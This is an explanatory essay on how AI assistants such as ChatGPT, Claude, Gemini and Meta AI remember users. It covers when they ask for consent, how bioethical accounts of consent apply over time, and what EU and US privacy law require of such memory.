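# Consent to being remembered by an AI assistant, and whether it stays meaningful over time

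## What does an AI assistant remember, and what is the user asked?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Early versions kept nothing about the user from one conversation to the next. Most assistants in late 2026 keep some information about each user, such as facts the person mentioned, summaries of earlier conversations, and conclusions the system drew. *Assistant memory* is anything an assistant keeps about a user and can use in later conversations.

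Memory makes an assistant more useful, since someone who has mentioned a gluten allergy once need not mention it before every recipe. It also keeps passing remarks long after they were made, in a form the person may never look at. Companies offer settings that let users limit what the assistant keeps, or erase it. These settings make memory a matter of consent, since users can allow some of it, refuse some of it and change their minds later. This might give people an informed choice, or it might just tire them until they click whatever makes the box go away. The evidence on that comes from medical research, website cookie banners and tests of the assistants themselves. Applying it requires knowing what the products keep and when users are asked.

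### From a conversation to a stored conclusion

The language model inside an assistant does not itself retain anything from a conversation. It computes each reply from the text it is given at that moment, called the context. Memory is a separate system that saves text to the user's account during or after a conversation. In later conversations, it adds the saved text to the context, so the model uses it along with the new question to compute a reply.

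Suppose that in March a user named Ana asks an assistant to help her write to her sister after a quarrel, and mentions an illness to explain why she missed a family visit. She does not ask it to remember anything, but its memory system records the quarrel and the illness. Over the summer she comes back with messages to her landlord, a friend and her manager, and each time she asks whether the draft sounds all right. By November, when she asks for ideas for a family holiday, the system has also stored the conclusion that she looks for reassurance. The assistant suggests short days and separate cottages, and adds some encouragement she did not ask for.

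Ana told the assistant about the illness and the quarrel, but the system drew the conclusion. That conclusion is part of her *inferred profile*, which is what a system concludes about a person beyond what that person stated. Her *relational profile* is the part of the inferred profile that covers how she relates to other people and to the assistant.

An assistant's memory can include conclusions about the user as well as facts the user has mentioned. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a summary that ChatGPT had built from Willison's conversations going back to June 2024. It listed a home town, programming languages and a fondness for pelicans. It also described the user as someone who "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone", and graded 25% of recent messages as good interactions and 7% as bad ones. Willison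 had noticed the memory when ChatGPT, asked to dress a dog in a pelican costume, added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a place mentioned in other chats. The model produced the printout, so its wording may differ from the stored text. It is consistent, though, with a separate investigation by Johann Rehberger, on which Willison relied, which found that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary, updated it often and inserted it at the start of every new chat.

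### Four things that go by the name of memory

Ana's illness would probably become a *saved memory*, a separate written entry about the user that the assistant stores at the user's request or on its own initiative. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores these entries apart from the chats they came from, so the entry would remain even if Ana deleted the conversation about the letter. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar system, in which Claude writes a set of topics during the conversation and the user can open, edit or delete each one.

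Users request few of the memories an assistant saves, at least in ChatGPT. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of assistant memory, cites earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries, and 28% of the entries contained personal information.

The conclusion about reassurance applies better to *history-based memory*, the material an assistant draws or summarises from past conversations, which changes as they accumulate. Willison's dossier is an example. OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. Its "improved" memory continually updates a broad summary, and the company now describes the itemised list as the legacy version. The difference matters a good deal for consent because a person could in principle read and approve a saved entry, whereas a summary that the system rewrites after each conversation has no final wording to approve.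 OpenAI also notes that the summary it shows users may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

*Connected sources* are the user's other accounts and files. ChatGPT can draw on files and on apps such as Gmail. Gemini's equivalent, Personal Intelligence, links Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and Google promised subscribers "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". The store can therefore include things Ana never typed into a chat, such as what her sister wrote to her. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in June that Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, planned to personalise AI replies with data about users that other businesses share with it. Users can switch off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

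The most explicit relational profile on record also comes from Meta. The company launched its new assistant, Muse, in September 2026 with privacy as a selling point (Fried, 2026, *Meta's new motto*). Within a fortnight, Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reported on a WIRED investigation for which researchers had examined Muse's internal instructions. The instructions direct the assistant to keep a page on each of the user's friends, relatives and colleagues, to update the pages hourly, and to cover personal history and ways to strengthen the connection. They show what Meta designed Muse to do, which may differ from what it stores in a given case.

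*Training* is the fourth thing, and people easily confuse it with the rest. Memory keeps text about Ana for her later conversations, while training uses conversations to build new models, which then serve everyone. Training usually has its own setting. In ChatGPT the switch is "Improve the model for everyone", and it covers both chats and remembered information. Before an August 2026 update, Microsoft let Copilot users refuse training and keep personalisation. Meta tells users on its memory help page that it "uses your interactions with AIs to improve AI at Meta", and offers no switch there.

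In Gemini, a single setting called Keep activity controls both whether Google saves a user's chats and whether it may train on them. It is on by default for adults. Personal Intelligence, the feature that lets Gemini read a user's email, works only while Keep activity is on, so anyone who uses it has to leave their ordinary chats open to training, although the two permissions have little to do with each other.

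### What starts switched on, and when a question comes

A *default* is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Jarin and colleagues list seven assistants with long-term memory, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the companion app Replika, and report that memory is on by default in all but Mistral's. Companies that address the point confirm this. Anthropic has memory on for its Free, Pro and Max plans, but off for its business plans, Team and Enterprise, until an owner enables it. Google announced that memory of past chats would be on by default when it launched the feature in the United Kingdom in April 2026 (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*), and The Decoder reported the same for the wider European launch (*Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*).

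That fits poorly with Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on the user's consent under EU and UK data protection law. It is unclear which user action Google counts as consent.

Three companies ask the user a question at some point, but about different things. Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?* describes a pop-up with an "Enable Memories" button that appears when a person first logs on to Vibe, the company's assistant. The button covers everything, including health, because Mistral cannot reliably separate sensitive data from the rest and does not want to process the sensitive data of people who have refused. Anthropic's Claude stores ordinary details without asking, but by default leaves out health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects. The first time Claude declines to store something because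 it is sensitive, a one-time notice offers to turn sensitive topics on. If the user accepts, a further notice appears each time Claude saves such an item. Claude does not store a few things, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks. Google asks when there is an account to connect, showing eligible subscribers a card with options to connect all available apps, choose among them, or connect none.

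| Assistant | Memory at the start | When the company asks | Keeping one conversation out | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | On | No question in the help page on memory | Temporary chat | OpenAI; Jarin and colleagues |
| Claude | On for individuals, sensitive topics off | One-time notice, when Claude first declines to save a sensitive topic | Incognito chat | Anthropic |
| Gemini | On | Card for connecting Gmail, Photos, Search or YouTube | Temporary chat | Google; Google; Google |
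| Copilot | On | No question in the privacy guide | Delete the chat afterwards | Jarin and colleagues; Microsoft |
| Meta AI | Saves details unprompted | No question; a "Memory updated" label after saving | Incognito chat on WhatsApp | Meta |
| Mistral's Vibe | Off | Pop-up at first login | Delete the entries afterwards | Mistral |

*Meta Introduces Incognito Chat* (Mazi, 2026) reported the arrival of Meta's incognito mode in June. Replika fits the table less well. It saves memories automatically, including details about friends and family the user mentions, and shows them in a Memory tab where the user can add more by hand. Replika advises users to delete memories only when necessary, since deletion may affect what the companion can recall. This advice may well be accurate, but it also discourages users from using the main control they have.

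### Three levels of control, and a missing fourth

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, sort the existing controls by how much each one covers. A user can switch off memory for the whole account, but then loses all its benefits. They can delete individual items, but have to find them first among everything the system has stored. They can also open a temporary or incognito chat, but have to decide to do so before typing. That is too late for Ana, who realises halfway through her letter that she would rather the illness weren't remembered.

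Xu and colleagues propose a fourth level, the *standing rule*, which is a choice made once that applies to a class of later cases, such as "never keep health information". Claude's switch for sensitive topics comes close to a standing rule, but Anthropic defined the categories and users cannot add their own, such as "anything about my sister".

The same action also has different effects in different products. Switching memory off in the current Copilot or in Vibe leaves the stored entries in place. In ChatGPT, switching off the reference to chat history schedules what the system derived from that history for deletion within 30 days, but saved memories stay. Claude lets users either pause memory or erase it. ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" makes the subject come up less often and deletes nothing at the source. Google says that a Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence switched off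 can still personalise later chats, though a user might mistake the switch for a private mode. To remove a fact that came from a connected app, a Gemini user must delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app. These are the companies' own descriptions of their controls. When Jarin and colleagues tested five assistants, some information came back after deletion in every one.

Users can also give instructions in conversation, such as "forget that I'm a vegan". Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, walked through the settings of six platforms between November 2024 and January 2025 and judged control through conversation to be flexible but often ambiguous. Such findings go out of date quickly. ChatGPT began to draw on all past chats in April 2025, after the walkthrough ended, and Campbell (2026), in *You can now see and edit what Google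 Gemini remembers about you*, reported Gemini's new controls on 18 November 2026.

### What kind of consent this is

Four terms from the study of consent help classify these arrangements. *Tiered consent* offers several levels or categories of permission instead of a single yes or no. *Revisable consent* lets people change or withdraw their choices later. *Dynamic consent* is a model from biobanks, which collect tissue samples and health data for research. It includes tiered, revisable choices on an online platform and continuing communication with participants. *Broad consent* is a single permission for a range of future uses not yet specified, usually overseen by a committee.

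Nearly every assistant lets users revise their choices, and several offer tiered choices. The current Copilot has separate switches for saved memories, for sharing data with Bing, Edge and MSN, and for personalised advertising, which Microsoft says may draw on saved memories. But leaving a switch on by default does not obtain permission. It gives users a right to object, which is useful only if they know the switch exists. Mistral does ask for permission, but one click covers whatever the user may later say, which resembles broad consent without committee oversight. Claude's repeated notices about sensitive topics come closest to dynamic consent, within the few categories that Anthropic chose.

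How often Ana is asked therefore depends on which assistant she uses. The help pages for ChatGPT and Copilot describe no point at which she would be asked under the default settings. Gemini would ask only if she were eligible to link her email, and then only about the link. Meta AI would save a detail from her message and then show her "Memory updated", though the illness may be among the topics it saves only on explicit request. Claude would ask about the illness but not the quarrel, because Anthropic counts "the people and places in your work and life" as everyday context. Vibe would ask when she first logged on, before she had a letter to write and perhaps before the quarrel. Mistral also undertakes not to save inferences, so Vibe should never save the line about reassurance. None of the other assistants would ask her about that line, and no company would ask her sister about any of it.

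## What makes consent meaningful, and can it last?

A user who clicks "Enable Memories" in Mistral's Vibe has agreed to something, but whether that agreement covers what Vibe stores a year later depends on what consent is and how long it lasts. Philosophers have debated these questions mostly in the context of medicine, where consent distinguishes an operation from an assault. Their accounts apply imperfectly to AI memory, because an operation ends while memory keeps accumulating.

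### Authorising and waiving

Faden and Beauchamp's *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986) starts from a list that doctors and lawyers commonly used, on which a person gives informed consent if she is competent to decide, receives a thorough disclosure, understands it, acts voluntarily, and consents. Faden and Beauchamp thought the list owed too much to malpractice law, which concentrates on what the doctor disclosed. For example, a physician undergoing a familiar procedure can give informed consent without anyone telling her anything.

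They distinguished two senses of consent. One, *autonomous authorisation*, is an act in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Going along with a proposal is not enough. A patient who submits to a doctor's orders authorises nothing, just as a child who submits to a school punishment has not given permission for it. Authorising means using one's own right or power to give someone else the right to act, and taking on some responsibility for what they do with it.

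*Effective consent* is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. In one example, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks carefully and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect. With memory settings, the reverse is more likely, since a user who clicks a box to reach the chat window may satisfy every rule without authorising anything in particular.

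Consent to broad permissions can still be meaningful. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make all the decisions about treatment. Someone who tells an assistant to remember whatever seems useful could likewise give real consent, provided they understood how much they were handing over.

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), start from norms that already apply between people, such as the rules that surgeons must not cut people open and strangers must not read their medical notes. A person who consents waives one of these requirements in a controlled and specific way, and the others still apply. Rivas Velarde, Lovis and colleagues (2024), in *Consent as a compositional act*, build on this idea and divide every consent into the person who gives it, what that person permits, and who receives the permission.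 In their account, what the person permits includes a timeframe, such as "today", "for 5 years" or "until I revoke".

On the waiver account, consent can never be fully specific, and adding detail does not always improve it, but it does depend on successful communication. Manson and O'Neill criticise treating information as something that flows from a sender to a receiver, because this hides the act of communicating. A help page about memory illustrates their complaint, since publishing it does not ensure that users understand it.

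On the waiver account, it also matters which norm a user sets aside by allowing memory, a question companies seldom address. A friend who remembers that Ana was ill breaks no norm. Keeping a written record of the illness, combining it with her letters to her landlord and manager, and drawing a conclusion about her character is much closer to what people accept only from someone with professional duties, such as a therapist. If so, permission matters more for the inferred profile than for plain recall, yet companies ask about the profile least.

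### Five tests

Both accounts took shape largely around single events. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the confinement of people in care, argues that permission for a continuing state makes heavier demands than permission for an operation. The person must go on grasping what they agreed to and go on being able to revisit it. Adding that requirement to the two older accounts gives five tests for consent to memory:

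1. *Knowledge*: the person knows that the assistant keeps information about them and that they have a choice.
2. *Understanding*: the person grasps what this amounts to in practice, including the sort of conclusions the system may draw.
3. *Freedom*: the person can refuse without pressure, and without losing things that have little to do with memory.
4. *Specificity*: the person agrees to identifiable kinds of storage and use, by an identifiable company.
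5. *Revision*: the person can change the decision later, and the change affects what the assistant holds and uses.

Ana's consent does not meet the knowledge condition if her assistant has memory on by default without asking her. Users who do know about memory may still fall short of the later conditions. For example, Gemini bundles linked email with training, which fits poorly with the requirements that consent be free and specific.

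It is less obvious whether a default itself interferes with freedom. A default is a kind of nudge, which steers people without forbidding anything. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, considers whether consent is voluntary as long as the nudge is transparent, works through reasons and is easy to resist. He concludes that those conditions need so much revision that a simpler one is better: a nudge undermines voluntary consent when nobody could justify it to the person being nudged. A company could probably justify memory to Ana by saying that it saves her from repeating herself. It could hardly justify it by saying that it left memory on because few people would look for the switch.

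Understanding is the most disputed of the five. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, challenged the idea that consent to research is valid only as an autonomous authorisation, and proposed looking at whether the transaction is fair instead. On a view like this, a company that explained memory honestly and clearly could rely on a yes from a user who misread the explanation. The company doesn't seem to be to blame in that case, but the user still hasn't made an informed choice, so the test of understanding stays. People can meet it without understanding everything, because Faden and Beauchamp require only "substantial" understanding.

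### Does a permission given in March still hold in November?

Suppose Ana's assistant did ask her in March, and she read a clear explanation and freely agreed to let it keep facts from her conversations. Her consent passes all five tests. The argument against relying on it in November is that consent covers a later act only if that act is part of what the person agreed to. Over time the data grow, and both their uses and the person change, so her answer in March may not cover what the assistant does in November.

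*Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) supports the premise about coverage. O'Neill argues that people consent to a proposal under a particular description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to its consequences, or even to closely related descriptions. Someone may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Similarly, Ana may let an assistant keep the facts she mentions without agreeing to let it conclude from them that she looks for reassurance. Her silence would not show that she agreed to this. O'Neill warns that people may fail to object because they have not noticed, because they are idle, or because they know that objecting has drawbacks.

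If Ana had agreed in March to "anything you can work out about me", her consent would have covered the conclusion about reassurance. But she would have understood less of what she was agreeing to, because neither she nor the company could have said at the time what the phrase would come to include. Biobanks ask their donors for similarly broad consent, and ethicists still dispute whether this is fair.

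Growth in the amount of data matters less to consent than a change in the kind of data. British guidance on blood transfusion, *Guidelines from the expert advisory committee on the Safety of Blood, Tissues and Organs* (2025), says that patients who need regular transfusions should give full consent at the start of treatment. Staff need not repeat the process every time, though they should keep the patient informed and formally renew the consent in certain cases. The twentieth transfusion is the same kind of act as the first, and twenty more facts of the kind Ana agreed to would be similar. The problem arises when the accumulated data produces something of a different kind, as when letters to a landlord, a friend and a manager together support a conclusion that none of them contained.

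New uses are the more serious threat. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who favour letting donors choose how researchers ask for their consent, call this the "expiry problem". Neil Manson, who co-wrote the waiver account, doubts that the problem is serious. Replying to him in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that broad consent does suffer when methods, purposes, types of data and governance change.

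For *When does broad consent expire?*, Ikhane, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people, including bioethicists and members of a community in Ibadan, Nigeria, where an international genetics project began collecting samples in 2001. The donors had agreed to unspecified future research in genetics. Scientists can now turn such samples into stem cells, a technique nobody had discovered when the donors agreed. Some participants wanted researchers to renew the consent every five years, one suggested a limit of about 20 years, and another thought it would last "50, 100 years". They agreed much more about how time matters, and several tied renewal to changes in technology. Ikhane and colleagues concluded that elapsed time alone does not end consent. They proposed that a radically new use requires new consent even after a short interval, while a modest extension may need only the community's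 reaffirmation after a long one. Interviews about one collection, some of them by researchers with long ties to the community, cannot settle the exact time limits, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

By that reasoning, OpenAI should have asked ChatGPT's users for consent again when the assistant began drawing on all past chats, not just saved memories, however little time had passed. Research ethics has a comparable rule. According to *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (2015), a review of policy on asking participants for consent again, international guidance calls for fresh consent after material changes and periodically in long studies, but is vague about the details.

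People do change, but this is the weakest premise. In *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent*, Lewis and Holm (2022) discuss miniature organ-like tissues grown from donors' cells, and note that a donor's reasons for permitting one use may not support another. They distinguish having permission from respecting someone's autonomy, which also requires attention to whether the choice reflects that person's own values. By November Ana may have made up with her sister and want the quarrel forgotten. That gives her a reason to withdraw her permission, but it does not cancel it. People even consent in advance on behalf of a later self, as they do in directives about taking part in research after they lose the capacity to decide.

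One exception is a child whose parent consented to a study. *A Tale of Two Capacities* describes the traditional rule that researchers should ask for the child's own consent when the child comes of age. Few users of assistants are in that position. For most, changing as a person makes the test of revision more important, and Ana can use her right to revise only if she remembers that there is something to revise.

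### The user who forgot and is pleased

Ben turns on his assistant's memory in January after reading the explanation, then forgets about it. In December the assistant plans a gluten-free dinner without being asked to avoid gluten, and he is delighted. If anyone asked, he would say he likes it this way.

His pleasure might seem to count as consent. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in a much graver setting, holding that adults who lack the mental capacity to decide on their care arrangements may still validly consent to confinement by showing that they are content with it. The court thought that such people usually have meaningful views about whether a place feels like home, and that others should give those views weight. It also said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

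Wells thinks the court confused contentment with consent. A person consents by communicating a decision that changes what others may do, whereas contentment is a state that an observer detects, and in the care cases the observer is the body confining the person. Almost the same objection applies to an AI assistant's memory, because a company that treats satisfaction, or mere continued use, as permission is judging in its own favour.

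Ben, however, has full capacity and did consent in January, though he isn't aware of it now. On a strict reading of Wells's requirement of a continuing grasp, his consent would be in doubt, but Wells concedes that applying ideas about one-time consent to a continuing state takes further argument. The strict reading would also invalidate many ordinary permissions, because hardly anyone keeps all of theirs in mind. It seems more reasonable to say that Ben's consent holds as long as the practice has stayed the same and he can easily regain his understanding of it, for instance from a visible label on the reply. In the Ibadan study, for example, a community adviser who called the old permission "still very, very important" also admitted, "We have forgotten about it since it was many years back."

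So Ben's consent *still stands though forgotten*, and he only needs a reminder. But if the company had meanwhile begun to infer his moods from his chats, his consent would have *lapsed*, meaning that it was once valid but no longer covers what the company is doing. His old permission would still cover the gluten, but the company would have to ask again about the moods. Consent can also lapse because the person withdraws it or an agreed period ends.

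Ana's assistant, by contrast, never asked for her consent, so any consent the company attributes to her was never valid. If she discovers the memory in November and likes it, that doesn't mean she consented in March. She can decide to keep what is there, but that would be her first consent, starting in November and covering only what she could see when she gave it. A notice saying "Memory is on" would be a fair reminder to Ben, but it would tell Ana about a decision somebody else had made.

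### Too many choices, and harms that no single choice reveals

The five tests assume that a person who passes them can manage their own privacy. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, has argued for more than a decade that nobody can. His *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) identified two obstacles that would remain even if everyone were rational and well informed. The problem of scale is that too many organisations collect data for a person to deal with each of them. The problem of aggregation is that harm often comes from combining separate pieces of information, so nobody giving up one piece can judge whether it will matter.

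Solove (2024) reports in *Murky Consent* that the average privacy policy had 2,514 words in a study published in 2008, and that those of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words ten years later. Shortening them does not help much, because short notices leave out what people need to know. Solove also quotes Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who observed that a complete notice would overwhelm even savvy users because data practices are "volatile and indeterminate". Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, describes their own privacy decisions as resting on "a wild guess".

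Scale is less of a problem for memory than for the web as a whole, because Ana deals with one or two assistants rather than thousands of organisations. But the problem returns if the company asks her about every item the assistant remembers. One remedy is to make each permission cover more and last longer. Solove gives the example of US video rental law, which had required a customer's consent to each disclosure of a film they had watched. After Netflix lobbied for something easier, Congress allowed a blanket consent lasting up to two years. The law professor William McGeveran objected that people who decide film by film think about each one, while people who decide once may overlook a film they would rather hide. A single switch for memory has the same defect, since people who turn it on may overlook something they would rather the assistant didn't remember.

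The problem of aggregation applies fully to memory. Ana chose to send each draft, but she was never given a choice about what the system inferred from all of them together.

Solove wants to keep consent because some people are happy to trade data for services, and a law that decided everything for them would take away choices that are theirs to make. Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", meaning a weak and limited licence that a company can lose, backed by duties such as loyalty to the user and the avoidance of unreasonable risk. Solove also thinks that asking more clearly may embolden companies, because a documented opt-in looks like real permission. Mistral's pop-up would then give the company a stronger claim than OpenAI gets from a default, even though Vibe's users may be little better at foreseeing what their chats will reveal.

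Solove still thinks it is useful to ask for consent. Low-risk uses of data could require only notice, since requests about everything make people take consent less seriously when it matters. Riskier uses would need an opt-in, and high-risk uses would need a warning that slows people down. Solove thinks these steps wouldn't make the consent real, but would make risky uses of data more burdensome for the company.

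## When does the law require consent to memory, and when must it be asked again?

European law often lets a company build an assistant's memory without asking the user. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds to "process" personal data, which includes merely storing it. The grounds are consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests, usually the company's own. The company must choose a ground before it starts and tell people which one it chose. That choice makes a good deal of difference to what Ana can do about her assistant's memory.

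### The grounds a company can claim

Three of the six could plausibly support memory.

| Ground | What the company has to show | How the user can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | The user clearly agreed to this purpose | Withdraw at any time, without giving a reason |
| Contract | The service the user signed up for needs it | End the contract; there is no right to object |
| Legitimate interests | A genuine interest, a need for the data, and no stronger interest on the user's side | Object, with reasons tied to their own situation; the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds |

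In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, that the contract ground covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. The court doubted that a social network needs to personalise what people see to provide its service. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, had taken a similar view in 2019. It accepted that personalisation can be necessary where users expect it as part of the service, but not where it mainly serves to keep them engaged.

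ChatGPT and Claude both work with memory switched off, so it is hard to argue that they need it. Replika has a better case because it is sold as a companion, and people would hardly sign up for one that forgot everything overnight. Memory is easier still to justify when a user asks for it directly. If Ana types "remember that I don't eat gluten", the company is only doing what she asked.

Legitimate interests is a more flexible ground for a company. The company has to weigh its interest against the user's, taking into account what people reasonably expect. Ana would probably expect an assistant to recall her sister's name. She would be less likely to expect it to infer from four unrelated letters that she needs reassurance, so a company relying on this ground ought to find that inference harder to justify than the name.

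Providers of similar features claim different legal grounds. Google relies on consent for Memory, according to its Gemini privacy notice. Luka, the American company behind Replika, told the Italian regulator that it relied on contract for processing users' chats. OpenAI claims both contract and legitimate interests for personalisation. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists memory as its first example of personalisation, then gives following a user's custom instructions as an example of contract and suggesting topics as an example of legitimate interests. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the August update, keeps both grounds. Neither version makes clear which ground covers a remembered illness or a summary of past chats, so Ana can't tell whether she has a legal right to object to them. This is less serious in practice because ChatGPT gives everyone an off switch,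 but a company can redesign or remove a switch it offers voluntarily, which it can't do with a legal right.

### What counts as a yes

Where a company does rely on consent, Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or some other clear action. Article 7 adds that the company must be able to prove that the person consented. A consent request inside a longer document must stand out from the rest and use plain language. People must be able to withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Making a service conditional on consent to something the service doesn't need counts against the consent being freely given.

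These conditions resemble the five tests from the philosophical accounts. The important difference is that the law requires the company to inform the user and give her a fair choice, but doesn't require that she understand.

Leaving memory on by default cannot amount to consent under the GDPR, whose recitals exclude silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that pre-ticked boxes don't count, in a case about cookies on a German lottery website. Google names consent as its ground, so it would need to point to something else Gemini's users did, such as a step in setting up the account. OpenAI avoids this problem because it doesn't claim consent for memory. Consent is the stricter ground, and a company can fail to meet it in more ways, which is one reason to avoid relying on it.

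Consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB gives the example of a ticket seller that collects consent to marketing with one click but accepts withdrawals only by phone during office hours. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. Once consent is withdrawn, the company must also delete the data it kept on that basis, since storage is itself processing, unless another purpose with its own legal ground justifies keeping it. The EDPB adds that if the consent turns out to be defective, the company may not switch to legitimate interests afterwards.

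In Mistral's Vibe, switching memory off leaves the stored entries in place. If Mistral relies on the click that enabled memory as consent, and the user switches memory off to withdraw that consent, the entries should be deleted too. Mistral could answer that switching off is only a pause, and that users can delete the entries themselves. That answer would be more convincing if the switch were labelled as a pause.

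OpenAI does ask users of its Free and Go plans for consent in one case, the use of past chats to choose their advertisements. According to the August policy, people who refuse get generic advertisements, which OpenAI selects using the current chat, the time of day and location, or they can pick a free version with no advertisements and "additional limits". This looks like a response to the 2023 judgment, in which the court held that users must be able to refuse such processing without giving up the service, and that the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent alternative. Whether a version with tighter limits is equivalent is debatable.

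### Health, religion and other people's secrets

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include data about health, ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion and sexual orientation. Contract and legitimate interests, which can justify processing other personal data, are not among the exceptions. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is *explicit consent*, which the EDPB takes to mean an express statement of agreement, such as a signed form or its electronic equivalent.

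Remembering Ana's illness therefore requires more legal justification than remembering the quarrel does. OpenAI's table of purposes and legal grounds has no separate entry for health data, though people often tell ChatGPT about their health. The company may rely on an exception it doesn't state there.

*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, records Luka's argument that people share sensitive details with Replika spontaneously and that this sharing counts as explicit consent. If this argument worked, the rule would not protect anyone who speaks for themselves, since every disclosure would count as permission. But telling someone something does not authorise them to keep it. A user who mentions her depression to get through a bad evening has at most agreed to a reply that takes it into account. The Garante's findings on legal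 grounds left the argument unresolved.

Under the 2023 judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. This makes compliance harder for any system that stores whole conversations. Mistral's single question about everything follows the same logic. Claude gives a separate notice about sensitive topics, which places the request where Article 9 requires one, but its effectiveness depends on how well Claude recognises those topics when they come up.

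Ana's sister hasn't consented, and she has no contract with the assistant's provider, which could justify processing data only about someone who is party to it. For ordinary facts about her, that leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis. For facts about her health, it is hard to find an exception that fits, because Ana cannot give explicit consent on her behalf. The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal activities, so Ana may talk freely about her sister, but that exemption doesn't cover the company. A strict regulator could conclude that assistants should not store health information about third parties at all. An assistant that followed this rule would also forget useful facts, such as that someone's child has a nut allergy.

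### When a company has to ask again

The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. According to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, how long consent lasts depends on the context, what the person originally agreed to and what they expect. If the processing changes considerably, the old consent is no longer valid and the company needs a new one. The Board also recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, but only as good practice. Ikhane and colleagues reached much the same view about stored tissue samples.

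All of that applies only where consent is the legal ground. A company that relies on contract or legitimate interests does not have to ask for consent, either at the start or later. It still may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, and it has to inform people before using their data for a new purpose. The duty to inform also lasts as long as the processing does. Guidelines that the Garante quotes in the Replika decision list "material changes to the processing" as one of the moments when it applies.

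When ChatGPT went from using saved memories to using all past chats, OpenAI would probably have needed to ask users again if it had relied on consent. Under its stated grounds, the purpose was still personalisation, so it only needed to tell users. OpenAI commits to publishing any new version of its privacy policy on the same page, with an effective date, unless the law requires another kind of notice. But few users revisit a privacy policy to check for changes.

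The June table of purposes had no entry for advertising. By August it had one, with consent as the ground for using past chats. The 2023 judgment had made it very difficult for a company to personalise advertisements on any other basis, so this new use of old conversations led to a request for consent. Ana might well care more about the first change, but the law gave her a say only in the one about advertising.

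The rules may soon change in companies' favour. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One of them would let companies rely on legitimate interests to use personal data for training or operating AI systems, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. "Operating" could be read to include memory. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for such a provision, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with Parliament come next, and the existing text applies for now.

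### The American model

US law mostly requires companies to tell people what they collect and let them opt out of certain uses, rather than ask for consent first. There is no general federal privacy statute. The best-known state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), requires businesses to give notice when they collect personal information. It also gives people the right to see, delete and correct that information, and to stop a business selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. None of these is a right to refuse memory as such. Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data, to what an average consumer would expect from the service, but as with the other rights, they have to find and use this option themselves.

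The right to correct matters more for memory than it did for older databases, because a memory system can save its own false inferences. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a hypothetical user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic and saves that. In Europe, the GDPR's accuracy requirement and right to rectification would apply. In California, the CCPA's right to correct applies, and the statute counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

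Some American states, including Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, require opt-in consent for sensitive data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from other data. California's privacy regulations require consent for uses that consumers wouldn't reasonably expect. So a Seattle resident may have a stronger claim to be asked for consent when an assistant remembers an illness than when it remembers anything else, which is roughly the European position too.

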